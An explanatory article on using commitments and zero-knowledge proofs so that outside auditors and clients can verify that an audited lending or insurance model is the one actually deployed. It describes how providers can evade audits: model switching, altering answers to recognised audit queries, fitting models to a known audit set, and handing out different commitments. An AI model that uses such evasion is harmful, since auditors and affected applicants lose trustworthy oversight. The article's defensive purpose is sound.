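# Cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs that tie an audit to the deployed model

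## The audited model and the deployed model

Cryptographic auditing of machine learning is a group of methods for checking a model that its owner keeps secret. The owner publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model, and then uses zero-knowledge proofs to prove statements about the model without disclosing its weights (the numbers that determine its output). For instance, the owner can prove that the model approves two groups of people at similar rates. Cryptographers developed both tools in the 1980s. The methods are mainly used in lending, insurance and other fields where a company has to answer for its model to outsiders who are not allowed to see it.

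A lender might use a model to decide on loan applications. As the model's provider, it keeps the weights secret to protect its business and the people in its training data. An auditor, perhaps a regulator, wants to know whether the model approves men and women at similar rates. A client whose application the lender has refused wants to know why. The lender's interests differ from both of theirs. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bank has reason to give a refused applicant an explanation that nobody can contest, because the true one might be used in court as evidence of discrimination.

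Secrecy gives the provider at least five ways to mislead them:

- It can use one model in the audit and another for its clients, or replace the model once the audit is over. The usual name for this is model switching.
- It can use the audited model for most inputs and a different one for some, such as applications from certain districts.
- It can decide with one model and compute its explanations from another.
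- It can keep a single model, recognise the auditor's queries and alter some of the answers before sending them.
- It can learn in advance which inputs the auditor will use (the audit set) and build a model that behaves well on those inputs and badly on others. Where the provider does this by choosing its training data, the name is data forging.

Yadav and colleagues describe model swaps. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) studies altered answers, and *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studies models fitted to a known audit set. Fairwashing is a broader term for presenting an unfair model as fair. The term goes back to a 2019 paper by Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues, which Godinot and colleagues cite as one demonstration that misleading explanations can conceal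 discrimination.

The refused applicant can do little about this alone. Checking explanations for contradictions requires decisions and explanations for many different inputs, and an applicant has only one of each. The auditor can send more queries but still sees only the answers the provider chooses to return.

### Two cases from 2025

In both of the following cases, a company showed outsiders something different from what its users got, or an unrepresentative part of it. Neither case involves a fairness audit or a lender.

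Anyone can search the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram by keyword in Meta's public Ad Library. In 2024 Meta knew that Japanese regulators were using the library to look for scams, and feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters used internal documents to reconstruct Meta's response in a report of 31 December 2025, which appears on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scams, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. A memo recorded that they found fewer than 100 such advertisements in the last week of the effort and none in its final four days. Meta's teams described the aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

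Meta then used the method in other countries, with a keyword list for each "meant to mimic what regulators may search for", according to a document quoted in the same Reuters report, as carried by Carrier Management (2025). Meta also set its systems to repeat their fraud checks on every advertisement that a new search in the library brought up, so a search could itself trigger a clean-up of the results.

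Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that any of this was misleading, saying the company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. Some scams did disappear, but the regulators were using their searches as a sample of how Meta dealt with scams in general, and a sample that the company has cleaned beforehand can't be used to estimate the whole. Godinot and colleagues, who use the case as their leading example, write that Meta avoided a regulatory crackdown this way. The Reuters evidence for that claim is weaker. Japan did not impose the rules that Meta feared, and a prominent legislator had praised the improvement, but the responsible ministry declined to comment, and its reasons remain unknown. Of the five ways to mislead an audit, Meta's conduct is closest to fitting a system to a known audit set.

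The other case involves two versions of Meta's model Llama 4 Maverick. Meta released one for anyone to download on 5 April 2025. The announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by having visitors enter a prompt and choose the better of two anonymous answers. The announcement credited the score to an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. The released version ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which warned that the differences in score between models are often marginal.

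LMArena said in a statement, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". But nothing indicated to readers that the results were not those of the free model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said that tuning a version for the top of the Arena had been relatively easy and that the released model had no such tuning, in remarks that Willison (2025) reproduced on 1 May. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different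 benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

Meta announced one model with another model's score, and many readers missed the disclosure. The discrepancy came out within days because Meta had published the weights, so LMArena could test the released model. When a lender keeps its model secret, an auditor has no public copy to compare with the model it audited.

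The leaderboard's rules did not prevent this. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that LMArena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one available to the public. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. Picking the best of many noisy scores raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. A lender that could repeat an audit privately until a model passed would benefit in the same way.

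### Commitments

A model can also change in the middle of an audit without any intent to deceive. Godinot and colleagues mention a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the algorithm under study changed without notice. Whatever the motive, the remedy is to fix the model before anyone measures it. The provider computes

com = H(weights, random string)

and publishes com, the commitment. H is a hash function: a public procedure that turns an input of any length into a short string, and for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. To open the commitment, the provider hands over the weights and the random string, and the other side recomputes H and compares. Hashing is one construction among several. Luck and colleagues write the general form as Commit(m; ρ), where m is the secret message and ρ the randomness.

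Suppose the lender's model has just two weights, 3 for income and 2 for years in the present job. A toy version of H adds 5 times the first weight, 7 times the second, and 11 times a random number from 0 to 100, then keeps the remainder after division by 101. The lender draws the random number 58. The sum is 15 + 14 + 638 = 667, and the lender publishes the remainder, 61. Later it opens the commitment by revealing 3, 2 and 58. The auditor repeats the calculation, gets 61 and accepts. If the lender had presented the weights 4 and 2 with the same random number, the auditor would have got 66 and rejected them.

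One of the two properties a commitment needs is hiding, which means that com reveals nothing about the weights. The toy version is hiding because, for any pair of whole-number weights, exactly one random number gives 61. If the commitment used no random number, an auditor with a short list of suspected models could compute the value for each and see which one matched.

It must also be binding, meaning the provider cannot feasibly open it to different weights. The toy version fails this test because a lender who would rather have committed to 4 and 2 can solve for a random number that fits. The number 30 works, since 20 + 14 + 330 = 364, which again leaves 61. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has 2^256 possible outputs and no known algebraic shortcut of this kind, so searching for a match is infeasible.

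### Zero-knowledge proofs

Opening a commitment discloses the model, which the lender wants to avoid. A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender convince others of a fact about the committed model without opening the commitment. The lender is the prover, and the auditor or the applicant is the verifier. Both know a public statement, x, but only the prover knows the witness, w, the secret data that make the statement true. The two sides agree on a circuit, P, which expresses the check as additions, multiplications and table look-ups on integers. The prover must convince the verifier that it holds a w for which P(x, w) = 1.

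The toy lender approves anyone whose score reaches 20. An applicant with an income of 4 (in tens of thousands) and 3 years in the job scores 3 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 18 and is refused. The public statement is that the model behind commitment 61 refuses an applicant with the values 4 and 3. The witness consists of the weights 3 and 2 and the number 58. The circuit recomputes the commitment from the witness and compares it with 61, then computes the score from the same two weights and checks that it is below 20. The applicant learns that both checks succeeded without seeing the weights. This is a small example of a proof of inference, which shows that a given output came from the committed model on a given input.

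The toy commitment is too weak to hold the lender to one set of weights. The weights 4 and 2, with random number 30, also produce the commitment 61, and they give the same applicant a score of 22. The lender could therefore choose whether to prove a refusal or an approval.

In outline, the verifier's confidence comes from random challenges. A prover whose computation is wrong somewhere can answer them only by luck, and random masks on the answers keep the witness hidden. Yadav and colleagues list three properties that such a proof system must have:

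- Completeness: if the witness satisfies the circuit and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if no valid witness exists, a cheating prover cannot get the statement accepted, except with negligible probability, however far it departs from the protocol.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing about the witness except that it satisfies the circuit.

Soundness in this form is not quite enough for audits. For any weights, some random number fits the commitment 61, so a valid witness always exists, but an audit must show that the lender has one. Luck and colleagues therefore use a stronger property, knowledge soundness, under which a prover who gets a proof accepted must have a valid witness.

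Even with a zero-knowledge proof, the decisions themselves can reveal information about the secret weights. If the applicant above learned the exact score of 18, they would have one equation in the two weights, and a second applicant's score would usually be enough to solve for both. This is one reason to prove only the decision and keep the score secret.

Yadav and colleagues cite a classic result that zero-knowledge proofs exist for every statement in NP, roughly the statements that a computer could check quickly if it had the witness. In principle, then, a lender can prove anything that an auditor with the weights could efficiently compute, but proofs about large models can require a lot of computation.

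### The demographic parity gap

The auditor still has to decide what the lender should prove. A common choice is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. For an audit set S, Godinot and colleagues define it as

d_S = p_1 − p_0,

where p_1 is the share of favourable decisions in one group and p_0 the share in the other. The model passes if the size of the gap, ignoring its sign, is at most a tolerance ε that the auditor has chosen.

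Suppose the audit set contains 100 men and 100 women, and the model approves 60 of the men and 48 of the women. The gap in approval rates is 0.60 − 0.48 = 0.12, so the model fails if the tolerance is 0.05. It would pass if it approved seven more women, but a lender that recognised the audit queries could reach the same figure by altering seven of the model's answers.

The 200 applicants are only a sample. The auditor cares about the gap among everyone the lender will judge, and a small gap on the sample is good evidence of a small gap overall only if the lender did not shape its model around the sample. The measure also ignores whether the right people get loans, so a lender that approved the 60 best-qualified men and 60 women chosen at random would have a gap of zero.

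### Joining the commitment to the proof

A commitment alone does not limit which rule the lender can choose. The lender could commit to a rule that refuses every woman, publish the string and apply that rule for years.

A proof requirement on its own is just as easy to meet. Suppose the lender proves that it knows some weights for which the gap on the audit set is at most 0.05. Anyone can produce such weights, because a model that approves everybody has a gap of zero. The lender can give a valid proof about that model and use a different one to decide real applications.

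The remedy is to include the commitment in the public statement. Luck and colleagues describe the procedure for an insurance company. The company commits to its model and proves to the auditor that the committed model meets the standard. The auditor certifies the commitment and may sign it. For every later query, the company sends the client its decision and a proof that the committed model produced it. Because the commitment is binding, both proofs concern the same weights. To switch models after the audit, or for selected clients, the company would have to break the commitment or forge a proof. Altering an answer to an audit query would require the same, because the altered answer has no valid proof. Yadav and colleagues extend the procedure to explanations by having the company prove that it computed the explanation from the committed weights, using a method declared in advance.

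This protection depends on clients, or someone acting for them, checking the proofs. It also leaves open one of the five routes, in which the provider fits the model to a known audit set. Every proof about such a model is valid, because the provider has properly committed to a single model that both passes on the auditor's inputs and makes the decisions clients receive. To close that route, the auditor has to control when the provider first sees the audit data.

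## Deciding between access to the model and proof about it

Most of this cryptography would be unnecessary if the lender gave the auditor the model. The auditor could measure the approval gap on its own computer and also look for problems that nobody had thought to write a circuit for. Whether cryptography is worth the trouble depends on whom the lender has to convince and why those people can't see the model.

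### What an auditor gains from access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for access. At the time, outside auditors of the leading AI systems mostly had black-box access, meaning they could only send inputs and read outputs. The paper argues for white-box access, which adds the weights, the values a model computes on the way to an answer, and the ability to retrain it. It also argues for access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

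They argue that a query can reveal a failure, but no finite number of queries can rule failures out unless the auditor makes further assumptions about the model. An auditor with the weights can calculate how a small change in each input would shift the output and use this to search for inputs on which the model fails, whereas an outsider has to guess or estimate the shift.

The weights can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might flatter its users' political views. An auditor limited to queries can only collect examples in which it doesn't. But if a classifier can't predict from the model's internal values whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to users' politics. An auditor could test the lender's model for traces of an applicant's sex in the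 same way.

Access to source code helps auditors detect deliberate deception. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which software behaved differently under test conditions. Such a routine can be hard to find by testing, because it is designed to defeat the test, but someone who reads the code may spot it easily.

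A zero-knowledge proof provides none of this, because it proves only the statement encoded in its circuit. A lender could prove that its model's approval gap is below 0.05 even if the model had another fault that an auditor with the weights would have noticed.

### How much access is enough

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum and consider access to the whole training process often unnecessary. Queries don't expose trade secrets, the same test works on any kind of model, and an auditor can feasibly repeat it. They concede that queries can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

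To decide what else an auditor needs, Cen and Alur propose treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The test starts from a presumption, for instance that the lender's model treats men and women alike, and the auditor has to gather enough evidence to overturn it. In the earlier example, the model approved 60 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women. If it treated the groups alike, a gap at least that large would arise by chance in about 9 audits out of 100, so the presumption stands at the customary threshold of 5 in 100. With 200 men and 200 women and the same approval rates, the figure drops to about 2 in 100, and the auditor can overturn the presumption. The auditor therefore needed more applicants, which access to the weights would not have provided. If the law instead presumed discrimination until the lender had shown a gap below 0.05, the lender would fail with either sample.

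For Cen and Alur, another advantage of black-box evidence is that an auditor can definitively attribute it to the AI system. The auditor can do so only if the provider has not switched models.

More recent work finds a gap in the argument for full access too. Models that are about equally accurate can disagree about individuals, so a firm can train hundreds of them and keep the one whose decisions it likes. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, simulated this on four public datasets. They considered only models whose prediction error was within 1% of that of a model chosen in good faith. For 48.5% of 200 German credit applicants and 12.8% of 1,899 applicants for home-equity credit, at least one such model reversed the decision.

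An auditor with the code and data could retrain the chosen model, get an identical result and find nothing wrong, because the discarded models leave no trace in it. Chou and colleagues conclude that, to detect this kind of selection, the auditor needs a plan of the model search that the firm registered before the search began. Access does expose a cruder trick, in which the firm edits a finished model's parameters to change one person's decision, but queries alone do not. A commitment to the finished model would not reveal either the selection or the edit.

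### When a proof is worth having

Secrecy, the reason providers usually give for withholding a model, is a weaker reason to refuse a regulator than it seems. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to inspect a model without copying it. The auditor can run tests remotely on the provider's servers, perhaps after developing them on a mock version of the model, or work in a secure room at the provider's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors already handle secrets under confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues argue that, under similar rules, model auditors could pose about as much risk of leaks as the provider's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. They have no data on leaks to support this judgement, but a lender that trusts its engineers with the weights would need to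 explain why a regulator's staff pose a greater risk.

Personal data are a more serious obstacle. The lender's training data are other people's loan histories, and Scaramuzza and colleagues note that disclosing such data often conflicts with data-protection law and contracts. The weights can also leak personal data. A regulator may have legal authority to see all this, but a private auditor or consumer group usually does not.

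The case for proof is strongest for clients, such as loan applicants. A lender can put five auditors under a confidentiality agreement, but not every applicant, and some applicants may work for its competitors, so a refused applicant will never see the weights. Without a proof, the applicant has to trust that the auditor did its work well and that the lender still uses the model the auditor examined. A proof of inference removes the need for the second kind of trust. In the audits that Scaramuzza and colleagues have in mind, someone can also verify a stored proof months later without the provider's help.

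### Access does not identify the deployed model

Even if the lender gives the auditor full access to a model, including its weights, code and training data, the auditor still doesn't know whether that model decided yesterday's applications. Remote testing increases the uncertainty because the auditor never holds the weights and has to trust that the provider's server runs the right ones.

Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap and acknowledge it in their own zero-knowledge proof system. Their proofs cover a set of committed files, which may not be the ones the provider runs for clients.

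An auditor with its own copy of the model can close most of the gap without zero knowledge:

1. It computes a hash of the model and publishes it with the date. The hash has to cover everything that affects a decision. If the toy lender kept its weights but raised the pass mark from 20 to 25, it would refuse more people with the same weights.
2. It collects real decisions, together with the inputs, from clients. If the lender chose the sample, it could leave out the decisions that a different model had made.
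3. It runs the same inputs through its own copy and compares the results.

If the lender decided 1% of applications differently from the audited model, a random sample of 300 decisions would miss all of them with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. A lender that switched models only for certain districts would be easier to catch with a sample from those districts. The check reduces clients' privacy, since they must give the auditor their application data. It also can't detect a second model that agrees with the first on every sampled input.

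The auditor can compare files directly, and the published hash lets a court or a second auditor tell which version passed. Chou and colleagues recommend that firms keep dated versions of their models, so that a contested decision can be checked against the model that made it. With the hash on record, the firm can't alter the stored version undetected before the dispute begins.

Luck and colleagues further argue that a provider of an openly available model can skip the commitments to the weights and use proofs without the zero-knowledge property, with no loss of soundness. These proofs take less computation to verify. Zero knowledge is necessary only when the person checking the proof isn't allowed to see the model.

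### What current law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many credit-scoring and hiring tools, to give authorities full access to documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as the authorities need them for their work. This can include remote access through a programming interface. The European Commission's *Article 74* page reproduces the provision as it has stood since July 2026.

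An authority can get source code only if it makes a reasoned request, needs the code to assess whether the system meets the act's requirements, and has exhausted tests based on the provider's data and documentation or found them insufficient. Confidentiality rules cover whatever it obtains. For a bank's credit model, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. Article 74 doesn't mention weights, though Chou and colleagues read EU law as giving access to the model itself in some cases.

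These rules do not bind lenders yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI embedded in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. An amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

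The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also gives the Commission's AI Office stronger powers over some systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office can enter business premises, order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it, and require the company to keep data and documents. A company that resists an inspection the AI Office has ordered can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover per day. An inspector with these powers could compare the running model with the audited one, but the regulation doesn't require the company to prove in advance that they match.

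New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. Its main requirement, as Cen and Alur summarise it, is that an independent auditor test the tool for bias before its first use and every year after, and that the employer publish a summary. Fines run up to $1,500 per instance. The audit reports an impact ratio, which is the selection rate of the least-favoured group divided by that of the most-favoured. A tool that selected 60 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women would have a ratio of 0.80. That just satisfies the four-fifths rule in federal hiring guidelines, but the tool would fail a test that allowed a gap of at most 0.05 between selection rates. If the employer replaces the model a month after the annual audit, the audit provides little evidence about the new model.

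In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender to give specific reasons when it refuses credit. Chou and colleagues class this as only a duty to provide documentation. The applicant receives the reasons but no way to check that they came from the model that made the decision.

The same researchers compiled 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, using a language model to search and then reading the results themselves. For each, they recorded what outsiders are entitled to see. An Idaho statute on bail risk tools is one of the most generous, guaranteeing access to the model and its training data. Several others leave the review to the organisation itself. None entitles outsiders to proof that the audited model is the deployed one. These rules rely mostly on deterrence, because a firm that shows a regulator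 false outputs risks a penalty if someone finds out. That may be enough for a large bank that could lose its licence, but it is less reassuring where nobody outside the firm could discover that the deployed model was different.

Scaramuzza and colleagues work through an illustrative audit in which a financial institution proves to an auditing company that its credit scores came from the approved model. The example is not a precedent for a regulator accepting such a proof. Even in the example, the proof doesn't show whether the institution complies with the law. The auditor still has to check where the input data came from, whether the proved statement matches the legal requirement, and which model is actually running.

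### Choosing a tool

Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, where an auditor checks a particular decision and wants evidence that it can verify again later. For a continuous, high volume of decisions, they prefer proofs of a random sample. Where all sides are willing to trust a chip maker, they prefer a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a processor that can attest which program it runs. All three methods require the provider's cooperation. Without it, an auditor can only send queries that look like those of ordinary clients.

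| Who needs convincing | What must stay secret | Does the provider cooperate? | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator with legal powers | The model, from everyone except the regulator | Yes, or under compulsion | Direct access, a published hash and a check of live decisions |
| Anyone, about an openly available model | Nothing about the model | Only if it has to supply proofs | Rerunning the model, or a proof without zero knowledge |
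| An outside auditor without access | Weights and training data | Yes | A commitment, with zero-knowledge proofs about the audit set and live decisions |
| Clients | Weights | Yes | A zero-knowledge proof of inference for each decision |
| Auditors or clients who trust a chip maker | Weights | Yes | A trusted execution environment |
| A journalist, or an auditor without legal powers | Whatever the provider withholds | No | Queries disguised as those of ordinary clients |

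## Committing to a model before the audit

The lender has to publish its commitment before it sees any audit data. It first has to decide what the commitment will cover, because after the audit it could change anything the commitment leaves out.

### What the commitment has to cover

The weights alone don't determine a decision. Suppose the toy lender commits to its weights, 3 and 2, but treats the pass mark as a software setting. During the audit the pass mark is 20. An applicant with an income of 4 and 5 years in the job scores 22, and the lender approves the loan. After the audit the lender raises the mark to 25 for one district and refuses an applicant from there with the same figures.

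The lender can prove both decisions against the commitment 61. The circuit checks that the weights match 61 and that the score falls on the right side of a pass mark, but the lender supplies the pass mark in secret and nothing fixes its value. The lender could keep the same weights and raise the pass mark for women only, so that a model that passed a fairness audit would now fail it.

To prevent this, the lender has to include the pass mark in the commitment. If the toy hash also adds 13 times the pass mark of 20, the sum becomes 927 and the commitment 18. With a pass mark of 25 and the same random number, the commitment would be 83. The toy function is still easy to cheat, but a real hash would stop the lender from changing the pass mark later. The lender could also publish the pass mark openly, as long as clients compare it with the one in their proofs.

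A full commitment covers at least the following, unless the provider publishes an item openly:

- the weights, including minor constants such as those that rescale values between layers
- the architecture, meaning which operations the model applies and in what order
- the input processing, such as how the software fills in missing answers or caps extreme ones
- the decision rule, with every threshold and exception
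- the random seeds, if any step uses random numbers
- the quantised version of the model, with its scaling factors, if that is what the proof covers
- the version of the software that runs it

Providers often have to disclose the model's architecture. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) treats the network's wiring as public and commits only to the weights and the values computed from them. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) list disclosing the architecture as a limitation of their system in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*.

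Input processing is easy to overlook. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) built fairness proofs for a simple approval model trained on American mortgage applications from 2022. One applicant's loan-to-value ratio was about 2,900 standard deviations from the average, probably because someone had entered a placeholder code. The researchers clipped each input to the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of the training data and published the limits. The gap in approval rates between white and nonwhite applicants then fell from 0.0911 to 0.0653. An auditor with a tolerance of 0.08 would have failed the model before the correction and passed it afterwards. The figures don't separate the effect of clipping the inputs from the effect on the fitted weights, but a lender that could choose the clipping rule after committing would have some control over the result.

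Most proof systems work on integers, so the proof covers a quantised (integer) copy of the model. The lender has to use that copy for its real decisions too, because it can behave differently from the original. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reports tests in which the integer version of a small language model chose the same next token (a word or part of one) as the original in about 85% of cases. A lender that decided with the original and proved with the copy would sometimes have no valid proof of its decision.

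If the model breaks ties at random, the lender can also redraw until it gets the answer it prefers, so the commitment should fix a seed and a rule for deriving each draw from the seed and the application. Hardware can introduce unintended variation too. Lim and Yong registered the same model ten times and got matching fingerprints each time, but 4 of 20 repeated runs on a graphics processor produced different text. They attribute this to the order of the processor's arithmetic operations.

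When an audit concerns the training itself, for instance whether the training data included copyrighted work, the provider has to commit to the data as well. In Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' protocol, the provider publishes a commitment to each training example, orders the examples using a public source of random bits, and proves that training in that order produced the committed weights. The random order stops the provider from choosing a sequence that steers the model.

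### Hashes, polynomials and authentication codes

The simplest commitment is a plain hash of the whole model, but the provider can open it only by disclosing the whole model. A Merkle tree allows partial disclosure. The provider hashes each layer of the model, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. It can later open a single layer by showing that layer and the few other hashes needed to recompute the root. *PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for data marketplaces, uses such a root to fix a model for the length of an audit.

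A polynomial commitment treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial, so the toy lender's weights become f(X) = 3 + 2X. The provider can later prove the value of f at any one point without disclosing the coefficients. In KZG, a widely used scheme named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, the commitment in its basic form, as *ZKTorch* (2025) gives it, is

com = g^f(τ).

Here g is a fixed element of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work back from a power to its exponent, and τ is a number that nobody should know. The lender uses a published list of g, g^τ, g^(τ²) and so on, called the reference string, to compute g^3 · (g^τ)^2 = g^(3 + 2τ). This basic form isn't hiding, so private versions add a random term.

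Anyone who learns τ can cheat. If τ were 10, f(τ) would be 23. The weights 13 and 1 also give 13 + 10 = 23, so the lender could open the same commitment to either pair. To prevent this, many parties generate the reference string together in a ceremony, each contributing a secret and then destroying it. The result is safe if at least one participant is honest. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point to an existing ceremony with more than 75 participants. Lim and Yong generated their own parameters to measure speed, and warn that such parameters don't protect anyone against the party that made them. An auditor should reject a reference string that the lender produced alone.

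Polynomial commitments based on inner-product arguments (IPA) avoid the secret number and the ceremony, but their proofs take longer to check. In *Artemis*, Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) found that checking a proof for a small version of the language model GPT-2 took 14 milliseconds with KZG and 6.6 seconds with IPA.

Interactive proofs often use authentication codes, which work between one prover and one verifier. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) describes the usual construction, known as VOLE (vector oblivious linear evaluation). For each secret value u, the prover holds u and a tag q, while the verifier holds two secret numbers, v and Δ. A joint protocol produces them so that

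q = v + Δ × u.

Suppose the lender's weight u is 3, v is 20 and Δ is 7, so the tag is 41. To pass off the weight as 4, the lender would need the tag 48, which it can't work out without knowing Δ. The verifier learns nothing about u, because v and Δ are random numbers chosen independently of it. But the verifier knows v and Δ and could make a valid tag for any weight, so a refused applicant couldn't use a record of the session to convince a court.

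| Commitment | Who can check it | Set-up | What binding rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Anyone given the opening, or a proof about it | Agreement on a hash function | Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash |
| KZG | Anyone with the reference string | A ceremony with at least one honest participant | The strong Diffie–Hellman assumption: roughly, that the published powers don't let anyone compute g^(1/(τ + c)) for a number c of their choice |
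| IPA | Anyone | Public parameters with no secret behind them | Nobody can feasibly recover exponents in the group (the discrete logarithm problem) |
| Authentication codes | Only the verifier who holds the key | A joint protocol with each verifier | The small chance of guessing Δ, plus the assumptions behind the joint protocol, commonly that noisy linear equations are hard to solve |

A lender with thousands of clients needs a commitment that all of them can check. With authentication codes alone, each client would get a separate set of tags and no evidence that other clients' tags belonged to the same model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a framework, Mystique, that converts between public commitments and privately authenticated values, so a lender could publish one commitment and still run interactive proofs against it.

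Each version of the model needs only one commitment. Lim and Yong used a KZG-type scheme to commit to a language model with 1.1 billion weights in about 6 minutes, and to one with 70 billion in just under 3 hours. Credit-scoring models are usually far smaller.

### Checking the commitment inside the proof

Every proof has to check that its weights match the published commitment, since otherwise the lender could use any weights. The toy circuit did this by recomputing the commitment, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues do the same for real models by hashing the weights again inside the proof.

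Recomputing a hash this way takes a lot of computation because proof systems are efficient at adding and multiplying large integers, while an ordinary hash such as SHA-256 operates on individual bits, and each bit operation takes many additions and multiplications. The circuit also has to hash every weight. Cryptographers have designed hash functions that suit circuits better, and Poseidon is the best known. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) likewise uses a hash that is efficient to verify in zero knowledge.

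Even Poseidon takes a lot of time and memory for a whole model. Lycklama and colleagues timed proofs for seven models with 8,100 to 81 million weights. With KZG, recomputing a Poseidon hash made the proofs take 3.3 to 17.1 times as long as proofs with no commitment check. For VGG-16, an image classifier with 15 million weights, memory use rose from 84 to 633 gigabytes. The check for the largest model, GPT-2, needed more than the 4,096 gigabytes of memory on the largest machine they had.

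Artemis replaces the hash with a comparison of polynomials. It relies on the fact that two different polynomials with d coefficients can agree at no more than d − 1 points, so a test at one random point almost always exposes a difference. Leaving out the masking, it works as follows:

1. The lender publishes a polynomial commitment to its weights before the audit.
2. When it makes a proof, the lender first commits to the weights it is using inside the circuit.
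3. Only then does it receive a random number, β. In practice the software derives β by hashing the proof so far.
4. The circuit computes the value at β of the polynomial formed by the weights inside it. This takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight.
5. The lender opens the published commitment at β, and the verifier checks that the two values agree.

If β is 10, the toy lender's committed weights give 3 + 2 × 10 = 23. If the lender used the weights 4 and 2 in the circuit, it would get 24, and the verifier would reject the proof. The weights 13 and 1 would also give 23 and pass, so the lender must not know β when it fixes the weights in the circuit. These proofs use number systems with about 10^76 elements, so a wrong model with 81 million weights would have less than a 1 in 10^68 chance of passing.

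The value at β would reveal information about the weights, so Artemis adds a random mask. A dishonest lender could choose the mask to cancel the difference between two models, so the method multiplies the weights by a second random number, which the lender learns only after committing to the mask.

With KZG, Artemis proofs took 1.01 to 1.15 times as long as proofs without any check. For VGG-16, Artemis reduced the factor from 11.5 to 1.1. With IPA, which needs no ceremony, the factor was at most 1.45. Lycklama and colleagues also built a variant called Apollo, which is nearly as fast as Artemis but depends on a KZG-type set-up. A reviewer found an error in an earlier version of the Artemis protocol, so implementers should use the corrected paper.

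Some shortcuts avoid the overhead by giving up part of the protection. According to Lycklama and colleagues, the open-source toolkit EZKL can link a proof to a commitment with very little extra computation by leaving out the random blinding values, but the result is no longer zero-knowledge. They found a related leak in VerITAS, a system for verifying edited images, where each proof reveals a little about the committed data. Adding random values can't easily fix this when the number of proofs isn't known in advance, as with a lender that issues a proof with every decision.

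Uddin and colleagues used EZKL differently, building the weights into the circuit. EZKL generates a verification key for each circuit, and that key serves as a kind of commitment. They acknowledge that this is weaker than a separate commitment, because an examiner who later received the weights would have no independent commitment to check them against.

### Publishing one commitment for everyone

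A lender can satisfy every check so far and still switch models by handing out two different commitments, which cryptographers call equivocation. It gives the auditor a commitment to a fair model and gives clients a commitment to the model it really uses. All the proofs are valid, and neither side has reason to suspect that the other holds a different commitment.

The auditor's signature prevents the simplest version, since the second commitment wouldn't have one. The signature doesn't help if the lender has had two models certified, perhaps for different products, and chooses between them for each applicant. As Lim and Yong point out, a commitment identifies particular weights, not the name a company sells them under. The auditor should therefore sign an entry containing the commitment, the product, the dates the commitment is valid and the audit result. The entry also needs to be in a public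 record that allows only one current commitment for each product.

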